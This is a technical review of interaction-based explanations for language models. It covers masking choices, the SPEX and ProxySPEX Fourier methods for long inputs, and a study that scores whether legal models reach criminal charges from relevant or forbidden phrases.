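All the effects come from prompts in which filler has replaced some of the words, and a model may respond to the filler as well as to the loss of the words. Ren and colleagues defend their second and third conditions by pointing out that classifiers often have to deal with partly hidden objects. This is a reasonable argument for images, but sentences in which filler has replaced most of the informative words are much rarer than partly hidden objects. When the average score did not rise steadily as words were restored, Ren and colleagues suggested that the model had not been trained sufficiently, but it may simply have been reacting to strange text.

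Qin and colleagues argue that a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning without introducing anything artificial. Most language models that write text have no such token, so the researchers used each model's token for unknown words or, if it had none, its padding token. In 24 of their 50 models, the padding token also marks the end of a text. That marker carries information, because in training it typically separates one document from an unrelated one. Putting it in the middle of a question might make the model disregard the words before it, and this disruption would then be counted as an effect of the missing word.

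The explanation also depends on which words researchers choose to mask. In the earlier "green hand" example, the pair had an effect of 1.2 when both words were input variables. If "hand" stays in the prompt as background, "green" gets an individual effect of 1.4, and the pair disappears from the explanation. Most of these studies choose about ten words to mask and leave the rest in place, so an effect attributed to one word may also depend on several unmasked words.

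Ren and colleagues tested whether the size of the units matters, using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Interactions remained sparse when the researchers enlarged the image regions from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7. This gives some reassurance about the number of interactions, but it does not show that the same ones appear each time. For language models, a useful check would be to repeat the calculation with several fillers and several choices of words, and trust only the interactions that persist.

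### Matching the scores without matching the steps

Even if all these problems were solved and a model had one short, stable list of interactions, the list could still differ from what the model does internally. Consider a program that counts how many of ten words are present and squares the count. Its AND effects are 1 for each of the ten words, 2 for each of the 45 pairs, and 0 for every larger set. That makes 55 interactions out of 1,023, about as sparse as the language models above. The program also meets all three conditions of the theorem, with p equal to 2. Yet it never computes anything for a particular pair of words, and the list doesn't show the counting and squaring that it does perform.

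The 55 effects correctly predict the program's output when any of the words are missing, but a program that actually checked every word and every pair would have the same effects.

Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than to the network's architecture or parameters. They see this as an advantage because it means their result applies to many kinds of network. But if networks with very different internals all have sparse interactions when they do the same task, we learn little about any one network's internals by finding that its interactions are sparse.

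Zhang and colleagues write that experiments and theorems have "rigorously demonstrated" the faithfulness of interactions as primitive inference patterns. Ren and colleagues are more careful. They set aside whether interactions resemble human concepts and ask only whether a small number of patterns can account for how the score changes across masked inputs. They add that it is still hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network, and that distinguishing memorization from logical reasoning is one of the unsolved problems.

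The evidence better supports the more careful claim that interactions are a fairly compact description of how a model's score responds to missing words, at least for the open models and short selections of words in these tests. To show that an interaction is also a step in the model's computation, researchers would have to look inside the network. They could, for example, find the components that respond to "green" and "hand" together, disable them, and see whether the pair's effect disappears while the other effects remain.

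Many practical questions don't require knowing how the model computes its answer. If a legal model's score for a charge rises when the prompt includes what somebody else did, that is a reason to distrust the judgment, whatever computation produces the rise. The main risk is that the rise comes from the filler or from the choice of words to mask, and researchers can test for that without examining the model's internals.

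## How can the method handle long inputs?

Each additional input variable doubles the number of model runs needed to compute every AND and OR interaction. Ten variables take 1,024 runs, 20 take 1,048,576, and 30 take more than a billion. Zhang and colleagues report 30 to 50 seconds per input. If that is for ten variables and the time is proportional to the number of runs, 20 variables would take 9 to 14 hours and 30 would take a year or more. A 300-word prompt with each word as a variable would take about 2 × 10^90 runs.

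The arithmetic after the model runs also grows with the number of input variables. The search that divides the score between AND and OR adjusts two numbers for each masked input, so with 20 variables it would adjust about two million numbers. *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up part of the arithmetic by splitting the AND formula into one small step per input variable, but faster arithmetic does not reduce the number of model runs.

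### Merging words and leaving words unmasked

For longer prompts, Qin and colleagues reduce the number of input variables by merging some words into a single variable and leaving others unmasked. One of their prompts lists eight characters from *The X-Files* and asks the model to identify those who are "bald or balding". The instruction has 30 words, so masking every combination would take more than a billion runs. They merge "bald or balding" into one variable and do the same with each full name. They leave words such as "from" and "who" unmasked, along with the standard text that introduces the instruction. This leaves 13 input variables and 8,192 runs.

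Merging words into a phrase hides their separate effects and interactions. In the earlier invented example, treating "green hand" as a single input variable gives it an effect of 1.5, but doesn't show that 1.2 of this depends on having both words. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel out within a phrase, so it may seem irrelevant even when its words have strong effects.

Merging words also lowers the order of interactions, since "green hand" now counts as an interaction of order one. An interaction's order therefore depends partly on how the researchers grouped the words, and several of these studies, including Zhang and colleagues', treat low-order interactions as more reliable than high-order ones.

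Leaving words unmasked hides more interactions. If researchers select ten words from a 200-word prompt and leave the other 190 unmasked, each selected word's effect includes its joint effects with every possible combination of those 190 words, as with "green" and "hand" earlier. Effects among the unmasked words alone don't appear at all, because they change every score by the same amount.

The result also depends on which words the researchers expect to matter. Lou and colleagues remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions from longer prompts before selecting ten words. But a study that never masks "and" could not find interactions like the strong one Shen and colleagues found between "electrical" and "and".

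For open-ended prompts, Qin and colleagues do not mask punctuation or the words on a standard list of very common words from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. That list includes "not", "before" and "after", so their rule would make it hard to tell whether a negation affected the model's output. In a multiple-choice question where they did mask "NOT", the word formed an interaction with "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" that had an effect of 0.52.

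Zhang and colleagues defend small selections by arguing that language models usually respond to only a few important pieces of text, so fewer than ten are often enough. Even if this is true, researchers still have to find the right pieces, and someone checking a model for bad reasoning particularly wants to find words that nobody expected to matter.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the workarounds change their conclusions. They applied both to prompts from Databricks Dolly-15k, a collection of human-written instructions and responses, mainly using Llama 2 models. The overall trends matched those from their multiple-choice questions, where they had masked all the words of the question and options. For example, the interactions in larger models again changed less when they altered the prompt's formatting. The trends also held when they reworded or reordered the instructions.

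This is decent evidence that the workarounds don't much change averages over many prompts. It is little evidence about the explanation of a single prompt, because Qin and colleagues did not compare the same prompt with and without them. Researchers could do so after computing all the interactions for a 13-word question. They could merge some words or leave some unmasked, and see which salient interactions remain. This would require no new model runs, because the 8,192 existing scores include all the ones they need.

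Qin and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues' work as showing that selecting words does not significantly harm the method's faithfulness. But if faithfulness means reproducing the model's scores, it can't reveal what the selection leaves out, because universal matching holds for any choice of input variables, including a bad one.

### Writing the scores as Fourier terms

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) can instead treat every word of a long text as an input variable, because it searches for the few important combinations of words without listing the others. Earlier interaction methods typically listed every combination up to a certain size and stopped being practical at about 20 input variables. A 100-word text already has about 75 million combinations of five words. Most of the SPEX researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, so this research is largely independent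 of the groups in Shanghai.

It does not search for AND effects directly. It uses the Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables, which gives each set of words S a coefficient F(S). The score of a masked input that keeps the words in T is

v(x_T) = Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(S)

A coefficient is added if an even number of the words in its set are present and subtracted if an odd number are. To calculate a coefficient, one averages the scores of all the masked inputs after applying the same signs:

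F(S) = (1/2^n) Σ_{T⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(x_T)

For "green hand", the invented scores were 0 with neither word, 0.2 with "green", 0.1 with "hand" and 1.5 with both. They give these values:

| Set of words | Fourier coefficient | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.45 | 0 |
| "green" | −0.40 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | −0.35 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.30 | 1.2 |

With both words present, the score is 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 1.5. The coefficient of "green" is larger in magnitude than its AND effect because it averages over prompts with and without "hand". Adding "green" raises the score by 0.8 on average (0.2 without "hand" and 1.4 with it), and the coefficient is half of that average with the sign reversed.

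Averaging reduces noise. Errors of 0.05 points per score add up to about 1.6 points in a ten-word AND effect, but they leave a typical error of only about 0.0016 points in a Fourier coefficient.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large and that each involves only a few words, usually fewer than five. SPEX uses these assumptions in three steps.

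SPEX first sorts the coefficients into groups. It assigns each word a random code of eight binary digits. A set of words also has a code, with a 1 in each position where an odd number of its words have a 1. There are 256 possible codes, and SPEX runs the model on one masked input for each. A word is present in a masked input if its code and the input's code both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A small Fourier transform of the 256 scores then gives, for each code, the sum of the coefficients of all the sets with that code. If 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum.

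SPEX then works out which words a large coefficient belongs to. It takes the same 256 masked inputs and flips a chosen group of words in each one, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of its words are flipped. The coefficient of 0.30 for "green" and "hand" becomes −0.30 if the flipped group includes only one of them, and stays at 0.30 if it includes both or neither.

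Flipping each word separately would take 1,000 flips for a 1,000-word text. SPEX needs 55 flips because it flips words in groups, which it chooses using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Such a code adds check digits to a message so that a receiver can find and correct wrong digits. In SPEX, the sign changes act as the check digits and the list of words in the set acts as the message.

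Small coefficients in the same sum can make some signs wrong, so error correction is useful. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the basic decoder is sure to identify the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, it can identify a three-word set even if two signs are wrong. A more elaborate decoder gives less weight to uncertain signs and can sometimes correct more errors.

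Finally, SPEX separates large coefficients that ended up in the same sum. It runs the procedure with three different random assignments of codes. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. A sum that had two large coefficients may then have only one left, which SPEX can identify. It repeats this until it finds no more coefficients.

For a text of 974 to 1,992 words, SPEX takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs, where 56 counts the unflipped inputs and the 55 flips. A text of 37 to 92 words takes 27,648. The number of runs grows slowly with length because longer texts need only a few more flips. With fewer than 15 input variables, trying every possible masked input takes fewer runs than SPEX.

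### Results on long texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples each from two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The input variables were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA.

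They measured how well each explanation predicted the scores of 10,000 random masked inputs that had played no part in the calculation, the harder test missing from the Shanghai and Tongji studies. A faithfulness of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predicting no better than the average score would. The comparison is with the best method that gives each word or sentence a single number:

| Dataset | Length of input | SPEX | Best single-feature method |
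|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20 percent for long inputs, which matches the result for the longest reviews. Much of the gain may come from pairs of words. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, single-word methods scored 0.68, a method limited to single words and pairs scored 0.90, and SPEX scored 0.93.

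SPEX also leaves a good deal unexplained in long texts. Its faithfulness fell from 1.00 on the shortest reviews to 0.71 on the longest, and the average number of coefficients it found fell from 370 to 82. The drop in faithfulness suggests that SPEX misses more combinations in long reviews, though the model may also rely on fewer of them.

The faithfulness test gives each word an even chance of being masked, so a masked version of a 1,000-word text almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words. A high score shows that SPEX predicts the model's response well when about half the words are missing. SPEX may still explain the model's response to the complete text poorly, and that response is usually what people want explained.

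Two other tests partly address this. In the first, Kang and colleagues started with the full text and masked the words or sentences that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, masking SPEX's selections changed the output more than masking those of the single-feature methods. In the second, they compared SPEX's strongest interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

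One test used ordinary words instead of filler. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 percent of the time. SHAP, a standard program for estimating Shapley values, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

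In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that replacing all four of these words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero, while changing only "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. This result can't be a side effect of masking. However, it comes from only one prompt, and replacing four other words might also have made the puzzle less familiar, so testing that would make the case stronger.

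### Using decision trees to save runs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs. It runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains a proxy model to predict the scores. The proxy is a set of gradient boosted trees, which takes much less compute to run. These are decision trees that split on which words are present, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.

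A short calculation then gives the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees without running the language model again. Butler and colleagues keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and on images with captions.

ProxySPEX relies on a hierarchy among the coefficients. When a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To measure this, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one word at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. This was true more than 80 percent of the time on average.

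This hierarchy helps because a decision tree chooses one word at a time, picking the one that most improves its predictions. If "green" already has some effect on average, the tree is likely to choose it and can then detect the effect of "hand". If neither word has any average effect, choosing either one first doesn't improve the predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial data, where the trees did poorly when there were ten random five-word coefficients and none for smaller groups of words.

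The ProxySPEX experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n input variables, or 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a 256-word text. SPEX takes 35,328 runs at that length with the settings above. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a single-feature method. It reduced the total time by less than the number of runs, because training the trees also takes time. Overall, it was about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on captioned images. Both methods are available in SHAP-IQ, an open-source library.

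### Turning Fourier terms back into AND and OR

A short list of AND and OR interactions can correspond to a long list of Fourier coefficients. Suppose three words add 8 points to the score only when all three are present. This single AND interaction produces eight Fourier coefficients of size 1, one for each subset of the three words, including the empty set. In general, an AND interaction of k words with effect c becomes 2^k coefficients of size c/2^k. An OR interaction of k words also spreads over all 2^k subsets.

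A function can also have few Fourier coefficients but many AND effects. In the earlier example, telling whether a sequence of ten digits has an odd number of ones took 1,023 AND effects. It takes only two Fourier coefficients, ½ for the empty set and −½ for the set of all ten digits.

A single three-word AND interaction gives every pair and every single word in it a coefficient of the same size, even if none of those smaller sets has an AND effect. The 80 percent figure for hierarchy in ProxySPEX is therefore what we would expect if the scores came from a small number of AND and OR interactions. It doesn't show that models build large AND interactions out of smaller ones.

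Large AND interactions are hard to find this way. If ten words together add 10 points, the effect spreads over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.01 each, which SPEX would probably miss. Missing them hardly affects faithfulness, because only about one in 1,024 random masked inputs contains all ten words. But the interaction adds its full 10 points on the complete prompt, which contains all ten.

Kang and colleagues give a formula for converting Fourier coefficients into AND effects, and Butler and colleagues give one for OR effects:

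I_AND(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

I_OR(S) = −(−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} (−1)^{|T|} F(T)

The conversion is exact if all the coefficients are known, but leaving some out can change the result a lot. In the "green hand" table, the pair has the smallest Fourier coefficient and the largest AND effect. If a search drops that coefficient, the converted AND effects become 0.8 for "green", 0.7 for "hand" and 0 for the pair. The two words then seem to work independently, yet the faithfulness is still 0.76, higher than SPEX's average on the longest reviews.

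Each formula also explains the whole score with one type of interaction. To get the mixture of AND and OR that the Shanghai group uses, researchers would have to divide each Fourier coefficient between the two types and search for the division with the smallest total strength. With 200 coefficients, this search would be much smaller than the usual one. Neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX paper does this.

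Zhang and colleagues list the sparse Möbius transform, a 2024 method that searches for AND effects directly, among the ways to make long inputs manageable. In theory, when few AND interactions are salient, the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of words. But Kang and colleagues, several of whom developed the method, report that it fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise.

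Zhang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues also recommend SPEX and ProxySPEX for long inputs, but both teams used small selections of words or phrases in their 2026 experiments. As a practical compromise, researchers could run ProxySPEX on the whole prompt, select the ten words that matter most in its results, and compute their AND and OR interactions from another 1,024 runs. The remaining words would still be fixed background, but researchers would no longer have to guess which ten to mask.

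## How can one check whether a legal judgment rests on the wrong words?

Interactions show which words raised or lowered the score of a charge. To tell whether those were the wrong words, someone has to decide which words should have mattered. Lawyers can often do this for a criminal case, because a charge depends on what the defendant did and what harm followed, not on the day of the week or what someone else did. In their legal study, Chen and colleagues therefore asked people with legal training to label the phrases in each case, then measured how much of the interactions' strength matched the labels.

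### The models and the cases

The study covers four open models, all small by present standards. Qwen2.5-14B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are general-purpose. The other two specialize in law. SaulLM-7B-Instruct was trained on legal texts from English-speaking countries and Europe, and BAI-Law-13B was fine-tuned on Chinese legal texts.

The English cases come from two datasets, ECtHR (cases from the European Court of Human Rights) and Learned Hand Crime, and the Chinese cases come from CAIL2018, LeCaRD and LEVEN. Chen and colleagues tested the two general models on all five datasets, SaulLM on the English ones and BAI-Law on the Chinese ones. They used 100 cases from each dataset, with ten phrases per case as input variables. With three models per dataset, this required about 1.5 million masked inputs.

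They describe the 100 cases as randomly selected, but also write that legal experts picked simple and uncontroversial ones. Presumably they drew the 100 at random from cases the experts had already screened.

The researchers shortened each CAIL2018 case description to the most informative facts, such as the time, place, people and events. To test for particular faults, they also added words that should not affect the judgment, such as somebody's occupation or emotional descriptions of an act. BAI-Law received the cases in Chinese, and SaulLM received English translations of the same cases for detailed comparisons between the two legal models.

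The prompt contains the facts, a question about what crime a named defendant committed and a request for a one-word charge. It ends with "The specific charge is", so the model has to name the charge without first writing out any reasoning. Chen and colleagues explained only the judgments the model got right.

### Labelling the phrases

After two senior experts had chosen the ten phrases, 16 people sorted them into three groups:

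- Relevant phrases contribute directly to the judgment, such as the defendant's criminal act and the injury it caused.
- Irrelevant phrases describe the circumstances or the defendant but are not a direct reason for the judgment.
- Forbidden phrases look important but would mislead the model, typically because they describe what another defendant did.

Chen and colleagues call the 16 labellers "legal experts and volunteers". All of them work in law or study it, and they have two to twelve years of experience. They include three people who have been criminal trial judges for more than eight years, an assistant to a criminal trial judge, and two master's students in international law. A majority vote decided each label.

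Chen and colleagues give two principles for labelling: avoid ambiguous cases, and avoid cases that depend on subtle differences between countries' laws. These principles help to choose cases, but they don't tell a labeller how to treat a borderline phrase. The standard is clearer from an example in which Andy stabs Bob to death on the street during a conflict, and the model's judgment is murder. Chen and colleagues label the stabbing and the death relevant, and the date, the street and "during a conflict" irrelevant. They acknowledge that the conflict may have influenced Andy's behaviour, but they count only the stabbing as a direct reason for the charge.

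Their main example has two defendants. Andy and Bob deceive Charlie, and the three of them argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model has to name Andy's crime, so everything Bob did is forbidden. The 16 labellers voted as follows:

| Phrase | Relevant | Irrelevant | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "morning" | 0 | 16 | 0 |
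| "had an argument" | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| "chased" | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| "with an axe" | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| "bit" | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| "slightly injured" | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| "hit" | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| "with a shovel" | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| "injuring" | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| "death" | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Chen and colleagues report no overall measure of agreement, but they give the votes for this case and two others. In this case, 93 percent of the votes went to the winning label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, works out at about 0.80, which is high. In the other two cases, the winning label received 95 and 100 percent. But these are simple cases, and three are too few to show how well the labellers agreed across all five datasets.

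### From labels to a reliable ratio

The labels apply to phrases, but an interaction may contain several phrases with different labels. Chen and colleagues divide each interaction's effect into a reliable and an unreliable part, using one rule for AND interactions and another for OR interactions.

An AND effect is entirely reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase, and entirely unreliable otherwise. For example, a joint AND effect of "bit" and "death" on Andy's charge would be unreliable because it would depend on a death that Bob caused.

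Since any one phrase is enough for an OR effect, Chen and colleagues divide it equally among its phrases, much as the Shapley value divides joint effects, and count the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. If R is the set of relevant phrases, the reliable part of an OR effect is

R_OR(S) = ( |S ∩ R| / |S| ) · I_OR(S)

and the rest is unreliable. The two rules give different results for the same pair of phrases, as this table shows:

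| Pair of phrases | Reliable share of an AND effect | Reliable share of an OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| "bit", "slightly injured" | 100% | 100% |
| "bit", "had an argument" | 100% | 50% |
| "bit", "death" | 0% | 50% |
| "morning", "had an argument" | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that under the AND rule, irrelevant phrases don't make a joint effect count as less reliable, as long as the set also contains a relevant phrase. In a robbery case, for example, a joint effect of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counts as fully reliable, although the victim's occupation should make no difference to the charge.

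The reliable ratio is the reliable share of the total strength:

s_reliable = ( Σ|R_AND(S)| + Σ|R_OR(S)| ) / ( Σ|I_AND(S)| + Σ|I_OR(S)| )

where R_AND(S) is the reliable part of an AND effect, and the sums cover only the salient interactions. A ratio of 1 means that every salient effect fits the labels, and 0 means that none does.

Because the formula uses absolute values, the ratio doesn't show whether an effect raises or lowers the score. If "bit" made the model less likely to charge Andy with assault, that effect would still count as reliable. The rules test which phrases take part in an effect, not whether its direction and size make legal sense. The first draft of the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, acknowledges that reliable interactions may not always be correct.

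### Judging Andy

SaulLM's answer for Andy was "Assault", and BAI-Law's was "Intentional Injury". Chen and colleagues consider both correct under the laws of the respective countries. They single out six of SaulLM's interactions:

| Interaction | Effect on "Assault" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | 0.47 | reliable |
| "bit" | 0.33 | reliable |
| "bit" OR "slightly injured" | 0.10 | reliable |
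| "death" | −1.04 | unreliable |
| "with a shovel" | 0.93 | unreliable |
| "injuring" | 0.19 | unreliable |

The reliable effects have a total strength of 0.47 + 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.90, and the unreliable ones 1.04 + 0.93 + 0.19 = 2.16. From these six effects alone, the reliable ratio would be 0.90 / 3.06, or about 29 percent.

The two strongest effects both come from Bob's part of the story. The phrase "with a shovel" multiplies the odds of "Assault" by about 2.5, and "death" divides them by about 2.8. Both effects make sense if one ignores who did what, since hitting someone with a shovel is an assault and a death suggests a more serious charge. Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to associate striking words, such as those for weapons, with charges instead of identifying who performed which act.

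The six effects do not show directly whether the model connects the shovel with Bob, because the names "Andy" and "Bob" are never masked. One could test this by swapping the two names in the description and checking whether the effects of "with a shovel" and "death" on Andy's charge change.

The three unreliable effects make up 71 percent of the six effects' strength, but they also nearly cancel out. Together they change the score of "Assault" on the complete case by only −1.04 + 0.93 + 0.19 = 0.08. A low ratio therefore shows that a model responds strongly to the wrong phrases, but not that those phrases decided the judgment. They could still matter in a similar case. If Bob had hit Charlie with the shovel without killing him, there would be no "death" to offset the 0.93 points from "with a shovel".

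The preprint's first draft also notes that a negative effect may support a different judgment that could also be correct. That could apply to "death", which is good evidence for a more serious charge against Bob. But the question was about Andy, so the effect is still a fault if the model used Bob's act to judge him.

SaulLM's reliable ratio over all salient interactions is 41.5 percent, well above the 29 percent from the six examples. Chen and colleagues' diagram of the case also shows the other effects, and the total strength of all the effects is about 6.7 points. The six examples account for less than half of that total, and a little over half of the remaining strength is reliable.

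BAI-Law's ratio is 44.5 percent. Its examples include the same three reliable interactions, with effects of 0.33 for "slightly injured", 0.17 for "bit" and 0.06 for an OR interaction between the two. The word "death" had an effect of −0.43. These four alone would give a ratio of 57 percent, so the examples make the model look better than the full calculation does. The three-point difference between the models is weak evidence of which is better, because they read the case in different languages and scored different charges. Chen and colleagues also consider it hard to compare models meaningfully when both have so many problematic interactions.

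### How the labels affect the ratio

The ratios for this case were about half as high in the preprint's first draft, at 21.5 percent for SaulLM and 22.6 percent for BAI-Law. That draft covered only the two legal models and CAIL2018 and did not mention a panel of labellers. Later versions added the general models, the other four datasets and the 16 labellers. The effects of "with a shovel" and "death" and the ratios for six additional cases are the same in the first draft and the published study, so the most likely reason for the change is that the panel labelled some phrases in this case differently. The published study does not explain the change.

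A second case shows more clearly how much one label can matter. Andy insults Bob, they fight, and Andy throws a punch, "causing" Bob to fall into a coma. In the first draft, "causing" was labelled irrelevant, but all 16 members of the panel later voted it relevant. That appears to be the only label that changed, yet SaulLM's ratio rose from 71.5 to 76.9 percent and BAI-Law's from 61.2 to 77.0 percent, so SaulLM's apparent ten-point advantage disappeared.

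The ratio also depends on how many of the ten phrases are relevant. In the case of Andy and Bob, four are relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. If a model's effects were unrelated to these labels, on average 40 percent of the strength of its single-phrase effects would be reliable, because four phrases in ten are relevant. The same would be true of OR effects of any order. For AND effects, the average would be 31 percent for two phrases, since only 14 of the 45 possible pairs contain a relevant phrase and no forbidden one, and 17 percent for three phrases.

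The ratios of 41.5 and 44.5 percent are therefore not far above what one would expect if the models ignored the difference between Andy's acts and Bob's. This comparison supports Chen and colleagues' criticism of the models in this case better than the percentages alone do. If eight of the ten phrases were relevant, effects unrelated to the labels would be mostly reliable, so a ratio of 44.5 percent would mean something different.

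Cases without forbidden phrases also tend to produce higher ratios. The case with the punch has four relevant phrases and six irrelevant ones. A single relevant phrase is enough to make an AND interaction reliable in this case, so two thirds of all pairs and five sixths of all trios qualify. The case's ratios of about 77 percent are still higher than the shares of single phrases and pairs that qualify, but part of their lead over the ratios for Andy and Bob comes from the rules rather than better judgment.

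## What did the legal study find, and how much does it prove?

Chen and colleagues report that, across their four models and five datasets, more than half of the interactions behind correct judgments were unreliable, interactions of only a few phrases dominated, and positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. They conclude that the models reach correct charges on problematic grounds. Their examples are good evidence that the wrong words can strongly affect a charge's score, but weaker evidence that the judgments themselves are unsound.

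### The overall results

The reliable ratio adds up the interactions' strengths, so "more than half" refers to their total strength, not their number. Chen and colleagues chart this ratio for each model and dataset and find neither the general models nor the legal ones reliable enough. The individual cases they publish look slightly better. They give ratios for both SaulLM and BAI-Law in eight cases, excluding those in which they vary someone's occupation. Half of these 16 ratios are above 50 percent and the average is 54 percent, even though the cases were meant to illustrate flaws.

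Chen and colleagues also found that low-order interactions accounted for most of the interaction strength, both among all interactions and among the reliable ones. They infer that the models guess charges from local cues instead of analysing the whole case, and therefore doubt that the models can follow long chains of reasoning.

The researchers never mask the names. If "bit" raises the score only because Andy did the biting, the calculation still counts this as an effect of "bit" alone. A preference for low-order interactions therefore can't show that a model ignores who did what.

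The third result has exact figures. The measure of cancellation is

s_conflict = 1 − ( |Σ I_AND(S)| + |Σ I_OR(S)| ) / ( Σ|I_AND(S)| + Σ|I_OR(S)| )

It is 0 if all the effects of each type have the same sign, and 1 if they offset each other completely. The table gives it in percent:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | BAI-Law | SaulLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 62.7 | – |
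| LeCaRD | 78.7 | 65.6 | 85.4 | – |
| LEVEN | 78.4 | 77.6 | 83.7 | – |
| Learned Hand Crime | 75.3 | 83.1 | – | 76.6 |
| ECtHR | 98.3 | 96.2 | – | 30.0 |

Fourteen of the 15 values are above 60 percent, but they are less extreme than they sound. If all the effects were of one type, 78 percent cancellation would mean that positive effects made up 61 percent of the total strength and negative effects 39 percent.

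Chen and colleagues treat cancellation as a sign of ambiguity and noise, and say that more reliable models usually have less of it. But even a model that weighs evidence sensibly would be expected to show some cancellation. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so a fact that favours a graver charge lowers the score of a lesser one. In one case, Andy punches Bob, who later dies. The word "died" lowers BAI-Law's score for "Intentional Injury" by 0.39 points, an effect that counts as reliable. Strong cancellation also occurs outside law. In a network that detects pedestrians, the 60 strongest interactions for one image included positive effects totalling 49.0 and negative effects totalling −47.9.

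### Three kinds of flaw

The case of Andy's axe and Bob's shovel is the main example of a model using another person's acts. Three further cases show the same pattern, with reliable ratios from 31.9 to 67.8 percent. In one, Bob stabs Andy in a dispute over Andy's thefts, and the model has to name Andy's crime. The word "stabbed" raised BAI-Law's score for the charge against Andy by 0.30 points, although Andy was the victim of the stabbing. "Stolen", the word that ought to matter most, contributed 0.92.

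The second flaw is relying on irrelevant phrases, including emotional ones. In the case where Andy punches Bob into a coma, "dissatisfaction" raised SaulLM's score for "Assault" by 0.30 points, compared with 0.79 for "threw a punch". An ordinary detail also had a large effect in a fraud case, where the defendant "chatting" with the victim added 1.66 points to SaulLM's score.

The third flaw concerns occupation, and it produced the study's most striking example. Andy walks home at night after "a day's work", and two men rob him at knifepoint. Asked what crime the two men committed, SaulLM answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge and "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer. Chen and colleagues also tried three other occupations. To keep the comparison fair, they explained the score of "Robbery" every time, whatever the model answered:

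| Andy's occupation | Answer | "robbed" | "a day's work" | Occupation alone | Occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" together | Reliable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 1.62 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.13 | not listed | 82.6% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | 1.58 | 0.61 | not listed | 0.06 | 84.0% |
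| Programmer | Not mentioned | 1.54 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |

The change in the answer is evidence of a fault, because the victim's job doesn't affect whether taking his belongings at knifepoint is robbery. This evidence doesn't depend on masking or on anyone's labels.

However, the interactions don't explain why the model's answer changed. Chen and colleagues describe the interactions containing the occupation as important factors in the change. The comparison between judge and volunteer fits this description, since the joint effect falls from 0.22 to 0.06, but the programmer case doesn't. "A programmer" supports "Robbery" as strongly as "a judge" does, both alone and in the joint effect, yet the model still switched to "Not mentioned".

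The model can choose "Not mentioned" over "Robbery" either because the score of "Robbery" falls or because the score of "Not mentioned" rises, but the study explains only the score of "Robbery". Using the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities as the output score would show which words led the model to choose one answer over the other.

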